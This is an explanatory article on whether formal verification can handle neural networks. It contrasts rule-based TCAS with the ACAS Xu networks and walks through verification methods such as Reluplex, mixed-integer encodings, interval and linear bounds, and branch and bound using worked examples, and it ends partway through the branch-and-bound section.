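# Can formal verification keep pace with sub-symbolic AI?

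## What are symbolic AI, sub-symbolic AI and formal verification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise written requirement for every input in a stated set. It was developed mainly for hardware and conventional software, where a person can read the instructions that produce the behaviour. Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) is also readable in this way. It applies explicit rules, logic and search to representations that a person can read, as in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Sub-symbolic AI, which today mainly means neural networks, instead gets its behaviour from large collections of learned numbers, called weights, that have no individual meaning. The most capable current systems are neural networks, and their developers mostly judge them by running them on samples. How much can be proved about them depends on the property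 in question and the part of the system it concerns.

### One task, two kinds of program

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance both ways. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe its logic as a large collection of rules. The central rule fits in a few lines. TCAS computes two times in seconds, each known as a tau:

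- range tau = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600
- vertical tau = altitude difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute) × 60

According to a booklet hosted by the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, TCAS orders a manoeuvre only when both times fall below a threshold, which is 25 seconds for an aircraft flying between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. Suppose two aircraft at these altitudes are 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, while their vertical separation is 800 feet and shrinking by 2,400 feet per minute. The range tau is 22.5 seconds and the vertical tau is 20, so TCAS orders a manoeuvre. If the aircraft were 5 nautical miles apart, the range tau would be 37.5 seconds and TCAS would not order one. The full system has many more rules, including one for aircraft that converge so slowly that the range tau never gets small, but anyone who objects to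 an order can still trace it to the line responsible and see the 25-second threshold there.

Readable rules can still be wrong. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of an order to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. The other pilot was following a TCAS order to descend, and the system's rules at the time did not reverse that order.

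ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the hand-written rules with a table of numbers. Its designers assign penalties to near-collisions and needless alerts, and a computer works out the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each of millions of situations. A variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs. Its five possible outputs are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is necessary. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting 45 networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and gives each possible output a score, and the system chooses the output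 with the lowest score.

The layer sizes imply that each of these networks contains 13,305 learned numbers. Together these numbers determine when the aircraft turns, and no single one corresponds to the 25 seconds in TCAS. A training procedure set them, rather than an engineer with a reason for each.

The task did not require this choice. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, rewrote the same table as a graph of yes-or-no tests that reproduces every advisory exactly. The graphs take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes for each of the table's five parts, compared with 944 megabytes for the original part. Because the graphs leave out the table's scores, a fairer figure for the original part is about 94 megabytes. Without those scores, the method can handle only one intruding aircraft at a time.

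### A small network worked out by hand

A neural network is a sequence of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function in networks that people verify is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its input x into ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. The last layer often omits the ReLU.

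Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons compute

- h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

and the output is 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07. For the input (3, 2), the neuron h₁ adds 0.99 and 0.40 to get 1.39, which is positive, so the ReLU lets it through. In the same way h₂ is 1.96 and h₃ is 1.03. The output is then 3.049.

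Bollig compares this network with another of the same shape whose weights are all 1, −1 or 0. The second network computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, which a reader can confirm with a line of algebra. It is less clear what the first network computes. It gives 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so a natural guess is that it also computes the maximum, with a small error.

### Specifications, verifiers and counterexamples

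Checking that guess requires a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, it could be that for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.1. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property or to find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails.

This network is small enough to verify by hand. Whenever x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the neurons h₁ and h₂ output their sums unchanged and h₃ outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07. For inputs between 0 and 10, this is never more than 0.07 above x₂ or 0.006 below it. The specification therefore holds for the infinitely many inputs in this half of the square, and we can prove this without running the network on any of them. It fails for some inputs in the other half. At (10, 0), the sum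 inside h₂ is negative, so that neuron outputs zero and the network outputs 10.853. The inputs that violate the specification form a thin wedge along one edge, covering about 3.8 percent of the square.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether a property holds. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes solvers that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they compute a set that contains every possible output along with some impossible ones. If everything in that set is acceptable, the property holds, but if something is not, the property may still be true.

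Soundness can also fail because of rounding. Katz and colleagues proved their algorithm sound, but they acknowledge that their program does not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a proof usually applies to a network computed at full precision, while the deployed copy rounds differently. The paper constructs networks that exploit this difference to make every sound verifier known to its authors give wrong results.

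Two kinds of tool come up repeatedly, SMT solvers and proof assistants. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a formula that combines logic with, for instance, arithmetic, and searches for values that make it true. To verify a system, one has the solver search for a permitted input that violates the requirement. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the requirement holds. Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver extended to handle ReLUs. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or another program supplies the proof, and the assistant checks each step against the rules of logic.

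Not everything people want from a network can be formally specified. Bollig points out that verifying that an animal classifier recognises dogs correctly would require a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. One can, however, specify local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for all inputs within a small distance of a given picture. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) concludes more generally that verification is limited to the properties people can formalise, and that some, such as ethics, may not be formalisable.

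### Two forms of claim

Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs, and φ for the specification. The proof claim is:

> For all x in X, φ(x, f(x)) holds.

The statistical claim is:

> For x drawn from a distribution D, the probability that φ(x, f(x)) fails is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated failure rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the sample was misleading. For instance, if 299 independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate is at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Some authors also call statistical methods sound. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020), "sound" means that the procedure errs with probability at most δ, a weaker guarantee than the one above.

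A proof doesn't establish what happens outside X, or whether φ was the right property to check. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the collision networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead, and approaching head-on with both aircraft above certain speeds. This held for all 42 networks they checked for it, but the proof covers only single outputs and doesn't model how the aircraft move. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property as the three things a verification problem needs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) included the environment. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, and worked backwards from collisions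 to see whether an encounter could lead to one. Usually within a minute, they found cases in which the original networks let the aircraft collide. These cases don't contradict the earlier proofs. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

Choosing φ is a separate difficulty. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from *Reluplex* against the exact table and found that four failed for some inputs, which they interpret as a discrepancy between the networks and the table they imitate. Some of this seems to be due to scope, since Katz and colleagues had stated two of the four only for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies both in those cases. If a plausible safety property is false of the reference design, someone has to decide whether the property or the design is wrong,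 which no verifier can do.

A statistical claim leaves open where the failures are. It also holds only for D. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the table. On situations where the table's answer is "clear of conflict", one network agreed with it 97.76 percent of the time; on situations that call for a turn, the same network agreed 57.44 percent of the time. So its failure rate is about 2 percent or about 43 percent, depending on which situations one draws from. (Disagreement with the table need not mean danger, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports simulations in which the networks performed as well as the table.)

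Sampling can also miss rare failures. In the hand-worked example, twenty random test points would miss the bad wedge about 46 percent of the time, and that wedge is large by the standards of safety engineering. Bak and Tran ran one hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17.07 collisions on average. With the aircraft also converging in altitude, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches produced no collisions, even though collisions were possible. The statistical claim would have been true in each case, for a small enough ε, but it is a poor guide to what happens if the inputs that the sample missed are more common in practice, or if an adversary seeks them out.

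### Three things people call "verifying AI"

The phrase can refer to a proof about the network itself, such as a proof of the head-on property above or of local robustness. The verifier has to account for every weight, so verification tends to get harder as the network grows.

It can also refer to a proof about the software around the network. For ACAS X, researchers have derived safe regions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) shows that an advisory is safe if following it in any permitted way keeps the aircraft inside such a region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes out an earlier version of the theorem. In that version, two aircraft that start in a safe situation never collide, no matter how many times the system chooses an advisory, rejects it unless it passes the region test, and lets both aircraft move. The theorem does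 not depend on where the advisory came from, so a neural network of any size could propose it, provided that the test runs and that the assumptions hold, for example about the pilot's reaction time. The original proof, in the KeYmaera X prover, took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

Some designs combine symbolic and sub-symbolic parts. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines one called a "safety net", in which a verifier divides the possible situations into boxes and checks in each box whether the network's advisories agree with the table. Where they disagree, the aircraft uses a stored piece of the table instead. Storing these pieces gives up much of the saving that motivated the network. Boniol and colleagues put the storage for one part of the table at 65 megabytes or more with the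 safety net, compared with half a megabyte for the networks alone.

Finally, people speak of verified AI when a network writes a program or a mathematical proof and a separate tool checks the result. If a proof assistant accepts the proof, the theorem is proved, even if no one understands how the network works. The network itself remains unverified, so each new output needs its own check. A person still has to make sure that the theorem expresses what was intended.

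## Why did the two kinds of AI come to be checked in different ways?

One of the earliest AI programs wrote proofs that people could check. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist in the mid-1950s. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding text of modern logic. It worked backwards from the theorem, searching for axioms and earlier theorems from which the goal would follow by a permitted rule. Each step was a formula that a logician could read.

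### From the Logic Theorist to program proofs

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, generalised from programs of this sort. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has all it needs for general intelligence, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be such a machine. They saw each program as an experiment whose designers could look inside it, and did not conclude that anyone should prove AI programs correct. If a theorem prover fails because it has too many possible steps to search, they wrote, people can find the flaw by reading the program alongside a few runs, without building a hundred copies and collecting statistics.

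The idea of proving programs correct came from people who worked on ordinary software. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces it to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare recalled in *Retrospective* (2009) that he had hoped to find axioms for programs like the ones Euclid introduced for geometry. His *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) starts from the principle that one can deduce everything a program will do from its text. The paper's basic statement has the form P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes.

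Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y using only subtraction, where both are whole numbers and neither is negative:

- Set r to x and q to 0.
- As long as r is at least y, subtract y from r and add 1 to q.

For x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises from 0 to 3, so the answer is 3 with remainder 2. We want to prove that when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is less than y. The equation holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so their sum stays the same. The loop ends only when r is less than y. The proof covers every permitted pair of numbers, including those nobody will ever try. It doesn't show that the program stops, and when y = 0 the program never does. Hoare acknowledged that his axioms couldn't be used to prove termination.

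Hoare contrasted such proofs with the usual practice of trying a program on a variety of cases and believing that it always works. He estimated that testing often took more than half of a programming project's time, but expected proofs to remain uncommon until better tools existed. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, independently developed one such tool, model checking. A model checker automatically explores every state that a finite design can reach and reports any that violates the requirement.

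Chip makers had a strong reason to pay for this. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so random tests were unlikely to find it. The company set aside 475 million dollars to deal with the consequences.

Developers of symbolic AI usually tested their systems instead of writing such proofs. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of if-then rules that engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists. These rules were readable, so people could in principle have proved things about them. MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules, and its developers at Stanford evaluated it by having specialists grade its recommendations for ten patients.

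### Learning from examples

Neural networks were also the subject of proofs in 1969. In *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the simple networks of the time and proved that there were things they could not compute. The easiest case involves a single neuron that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose we want it to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then:

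- The input (0, 0) must give 0, so t cannot be negative.
- The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
- The input (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ must be at most t.

If both weights are greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. This contradicts the last requirement, so no choice of weights works.

A hidden layer of neurons between input and output removes this limit, but researchers then need a way to set the hidden weights. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates, for each weight, how much the error on the training examples would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Developers now had to collect examples with the right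 answers attached instead of writing down a rule for the task.

A network with enough weights can memorise its examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and measure accuracy on those. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the average error of a fixed model on n independent examples typically differs from its true average by an amount on the order of 1/√n or less. If a network gets 90 percent of 10,000 held-out examples right, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. The number of weights doesn't appear in this calculation, so the same 10,000 examples would be enough to test a network a million times larger, although proving something about that network would be harder.

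Accuracy on held-out data also gave researchers a common way to compare methods. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, soon dominated image recognition.

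Logic was of little use for such tasks. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026), who favour combining the two traditions, list the obstacles that logic-based AI had met. Complete knowledge of a domain is rarely available, it is hard to be sure that a logical statement is true without exception, and data from cameras and microphones are too large to handle as logical statements. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible versions.

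Some researchers thought that statistics was the right approach in principle. Maruyama's *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* describes a dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. Chomsky held that a statistical model could approximate a body of text better and better while teaching us nothing about the language. Norvig answered that languages are contingent products of evolution and cultural change, so only probabilistic models seem able to analyse them. If Norvig is right, there may be no exact rules of English to verify a language model against, and measured accuracy would be the natural standard.

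### The system, the environment and the property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* lists three inputs to a verification problem: the system (S), its environment (E) and the property to prove (Φ). A useful comparison is between Hoare's division program and a car's automatic brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images.

For the division program, Φ is a line of algebra. The pedestrian detector, like Bollig's animal classifier, has no such Φ, because nobody has written a definition of which images show a pedestrian. Developers use labelled photographs instead, but the labels give the right answer only for those photographs. The number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than four million digits.

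E is just as simple for the division program. Its inputs are two non-negative whole numbers, and nothing else can affect the result as long as the computer does arithmetic correctly. The brake has to work among other drivers, in all sorts of weather and with a lens that may be dirty. Its developers describe this environment only indirectly, through the data they collect, but a verifier needs an explicit description. If the description lets other vehicles do anything, some sequence of events will end in a crash and the proof will fail. The description therefore has to rule out some behaviour, and the proof holds only as long as real drivers avoid that behaviour.

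These two gaps come from the task, so a hand-written pedestrian detector would have them too. They affect neural networks so often because people use networks for tasks they cannot write rules for. The collision avoidance networks are an exception, because their inputs are physical quantities a specification can refer to directly.

With S, the difference comes from the network itself. Its developers have every weight, and the weights define its behaviour as exactly as source code would, but the developers have no way to divide the network into parts that they can reason about separately. In Hoare's system, if each part of a program guarantees what the next part requires, proofs of the parts can be combined into a proof of the whole. A programmer can prove a subroutine correct once, use that result in the proof of every program that calls it, and later replace the subroutine with any other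 that meets the same specification.

One can also cut a network in two between layers, and Hoare's rule would still apply, but someone then has to say what the thousands of numbers passing through the cut should satisfy. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single neurons are meaningful units. The images that most strongly activated a given neuron seemed to have something in common, but the images that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons seemed to have just as much in common. Individual neurons are therefore poor candidates for the role that subroutines play in a program. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, are looking for better candidates, and György and colleagues suggest that formal verification might build on this research.

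### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation method to search for a very small change to each image's pixels that would make the network misclassify it. They found such a change for every image they tried, even though the networks had low error rates on held-out data. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. On some datasets, people could not see the difference between the altered image and the original, and the same altered image often caused errors in other networks with different designs or training data.

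However, the changes have to be chosen. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until the images were hard to read, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly when the researchers used much smaller changes that they had searched for.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness, for a simple reason. A linear classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight has size m, and we change every input by a small amount ε. If we raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the others, every change increases the score, which rises by εmn. If we choose the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about εm√n. For a colour image of 1,000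 by 600 pixels, n is 1.8 million, so the chosen change is about 1,300 times as effective as the random one. Nobody chooses the images in a held-out test this way, so a classifier's measured accuracy can be high, and correct, even when a small, chosen change to any of those images would make it fail.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. This can't be literally true of a ReLU network, because its output changes continuously. Around any input that the network classifies by a clear margin, there is a region, however small, where the answer stays the same. The size of that region depends on the network and the input, and proofs of local robustness are meant to measure it.

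Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the weakness can arise without any training, so bad training data cannot be its only cause. They considered convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, with random weights and two possible answers. For a given input, a single step in the direction that changes the output fastest will flip the answer with a probability of at least 95 percent. Unless many of the input's values are close to zero, the length of this step is 1/√d of the length of the input, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of input values. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, although they conjecture that it extends to that case. The theorem also leaves open how much training can help.

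### Can learning from examples produce exact correctness?

An adversarial example usually requires someone to look for it. György and colleagues argue that statistical learning has a problem even without an adversary when every input has a definite right answer, as in arithmetic and logical deduction, because it aims for a low average error over some distribution of inputs. They want researchers to aim instead for exact learning, which counts a system as successful only if it is right on every well-formed input.

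The paper's main example is comparing two whole numbers of m binary digits each. One rule answers yes if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and another answers yes only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵐ for numbers drawn at random. A learner that has never seen a tie cannot tell which rule produced its examples. The paper proves that with fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ random examples, any learning method has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. For 32-digit numbers, this is about 2.1 billion examples. A network that learned the wrong rule would make about one mistake in 4.3 billion random comparisons, so it would almost certainly score 100 percent on held-out examples.

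The paper shows that common learning methods can't favour the right rule, because they treat the two rules symmetrically. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answers turns one rule into the other, and an ordinary network that starts from random weights is not biased towards any input position or towards yes or no.

The result applies to examples drawn at random, and far fewer can be enough if they are chosen deliberately. György and colleagues prove that one standard method, the maximum-margin classifier, can learn any linear rule on d binary digits exactly from some set of at most 2d + 2 examples. Both comparison rules are linear, so for two 32-digit numbers, 130 well-chosen examples are enough instead of billions. But whoever picks the examples has to know the rule already, and György and colleagues expect that a neural network trained on the same set would do very poorly.

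They also state the obvious reply to their position, that statistical methods keep improving. Developers find failures, add training data and repeat, and this may eventually lead to exact learning or at least remove every mistake that matters in practice. Later results support this reply more strongly than the paper does. The paper lists GPT-4's success rate of 0.6 percent on a set of travel-planning problems as one failure, but current models are far more capable. One of the paper's own experiments also supports the reply. The authors trained a small language model on logic puzzles from one generator and tested it on puzzles from another. When they trained it to write out its reasoning step by step, its accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles was 0.999, much better than when it answered directly.

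György and colleagues respond that 0.999 is still not exact, and that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once AI systems have enough power for a mistake to be catastrophic. How much a rare error matters depends on the use. One error in 4.3 billion comparisons is harmless in a shopping list, but it might not be in a security check that an attacker can deliberately query with equal numbers. Better training can make such errors rarer, but random tests are then even less likely to reveal them.

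Checking every case isn't practical either. There are 2²ᵐ pairs of m-digit binary numbers, and for m = 32, testing a billion pairs per second would take more than 580 years. For a human-written comparison routine, a short argument in Hoare's style covers all the pairs. To cover them all for a trained network, a verifier such as Reluplex has to analyze the network's equations instead of running the network on each input.

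## How can a property of a neural network be proved?

A ReLU network consists of linear equations and switches, which are the ReLUs. A neuron is active if its ReLU passes its sum on, and inactive if the ReLU replaces the sum with zero. If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, as Bollig's did, and properties would be easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination.

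A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂
- z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The output is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0.5, 0.5). We want to prove that y is at most 1.2 for every permitted input.

### Searching for a violation

One approach is to write down the network together with the opposite of the requirement, and ask a solver whether anything satisfies both. If we write f₁ and f₂ for the outputs of the two neurons, the constraints are:

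- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- f₁ = ReLU(z₁) and f₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂ and y ≥ 1.2

The same method applies to local robustness. The inputs are then all the points in a small box around a given picture, and a violation is an input for which some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. With ten classes, there are nine checks, one for each wrong class.

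Without the third line, the constraints would form a linear program, which the simplex method usually solves quickly. This method keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts the values that are outside their limits one at a time, until all of them are within their limits or one cannot be brought within its limits. The ReLUs make the problem hard. An ordinary SMT solver treats each one as an either-or choice, and in the worst case it has to solve a separate linear program for every combination. For 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

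Reluplex postpones these choices. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method so that a neuron's sum and its output can be temporarily mismatched. The program repairs these mismatches in the same way as values outside their limits. Suppose we ask whether y can reach 0.9, and the program starts with both inputs at 0. It raises f₁ to 0.9 to get the required output. Because z₁ is still 0, it no longer matches f₁, so the program raises z₁ to 0.9 by setting x₁ to 0.9. This makes z₂ equal to −0.1, which is consistent with f₂ = 0. All the constraints now hold, so (0.9, 0) is an answer, and the program found it without having to guess whether any neuron was active.

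It can also deduce the state of a neuron from the limits on other variables, which settles the original question about 1.2. Neither sum can exceed 1, so neither neuron can output more than 1. For y to reach 1.2, each neuron would have to output at least 0.2, so both would have to be active. Then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 1, and x₁ would have to be at least 1.1. That is not allowed, so the requirement holds.

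In larger networks, such deductions alone do not settle the question. If Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Each split gives it new limits to deduce from. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons, the program could deduce the states of all the others.

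Mixed-integer programming is an older technique that can handle the same constraints. It adds a variable a for each neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and replaces f = ReLU(z) with linear constraints:

- f ≥ 0, f ≤ M × a and z ≤ M × a
- z − M × (1 − a) ≤ f ≤ z + M × (1 − a)

M is a constant large enough not to exclude any value that can occur. If a = 1, the second line forces f to equal z. If a = 0, the first line forces f to be 0 and z to be at most 0.

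Solvers usually start by letting a take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and gives an upper limit on y. This limit depends on M. In the example, M = 1 is large enough and gives a limit of 1.5. With M = 100 the constraints are still correct, but the limit is 100.5. It therefore helps to know in advance how large each neuron's sum can get.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the collision avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The commercial solver Gurobi, which used a mixed-integer encoding with a very large constant M, answered three within a second or so and ran out of time on the other five. The researchers found from its logs that it ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Two of the four SMT solvers answered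 two questions each, and the other two answered none.

### Interval bounds

Another approach is to calculate limits that the output can't exceed, without searching for a violation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a sum, the program multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adds up the results and the bias. To get the lower limit, it swaps the two input limits.

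In the example, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Their ReLUs therefore lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.2.

The calculation treats the two neurons as if they were independent. The first outputs 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (1, 1), so they never both output 1 for the same input, but the intervals do not contain this information. In deep networks the error builds up from layer to layer. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals in place of more precise bounds for some hidden neurons so that they could split a verifier's work between two graphics processors (GPUs). This changed the lower limits on the outputs by up to 5.64 for a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and by up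 to 792 for a six-layer network.

### Linear bounds

We can keep track of the connection between the neurons by bounding each ReLU with a straight line instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 + (z₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The input x₂ raises one neuron's sum and lowers the other's by the same amount, so it cancels out. The limit falls from 2 to 1.5, which is still more than 1.2. The rest of the error comes from the line. At (1, 0), for instance, z₂ is 0 and the second neuron outputs 0, but the line allows 0.5.

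Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a method for deep networks called CROWN. To find an upper limit on an output, it works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line above it if its coefficient in the sum is positive, and with a line below it if the coefficient is negative.
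3. Substitute the equations of the previous layer, and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger.

The lines depend on the range of each neuron's sum. If the sum lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). To find this range, the program has to bound the earlier layers first. If a sum can't change sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive, and a single line represents it exactly. In the example, if x₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, both sums are positive, and y is exactly 2x₁ − 1. This is why proofs about small regions tend to be easier.

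The lower line can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1. All of these stay below the ReLU and give valid bounds, but some bounds are tighter than others. Suppose the output were ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), whose true maximum is 1. With α = 1 for the second neuron, the upper bound is 1.5, and with α = 0 it is exactly 1. A later version of the method, α-CROWN, starts with some choice of slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training improves weights. It can stop at any time because every choice of slopes it tries gives a valid bound.

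Zhang and colleagues could compute a bound for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. They could also handle activation functions other than ReLU, because the method only needs a line above the function and a line below it. However, the method is incomplete, so a limit of 1.5 does not show whether y can exceed 1.2.

A linear-programming solver can do somewhat better by using two lower lines for each ReLU at once, 0 and z. Together with the upper line, they enclose the ReLU in a triangle. However, the solver is much slower and hard to run on GPUs. In the example, it gives the same result, 1.5.

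### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each separately. It sets aside the cases where the bound is tight enough and splits the others again.

A verifier can split the inputs. Suppose we cut the range of x₂ into strips of width q and use plain intervals in each strip. If a strip starts at c, then z₁ is at most 1 − c and z₂ is at most c + q, so y is at most 1 + q. Five strips of width 0.2 are enough to prove that y is at most 1.2. We would need 100 strips to prove that y is at most 1.01. No number of strips would prove that y is at most 1, although that bound is true.

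Splitting the input ranges works best when a network has few inputs. The program ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), does this for the collision avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. For one property it used 262,144 pieces. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces.

For networks with many inputs, it is usually better to split on the state of a neuron. In the example:

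- If z₁ is negative, the first neuron outputs 0. The line for the second neuron gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 1, so this case is settled.
- If z₁ is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x₁ − x₂. With the line for the second neuron, y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can be as large as 1.5. We have to split again.
  - If z₂ is negative, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
  - If z₂ is at least 0, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

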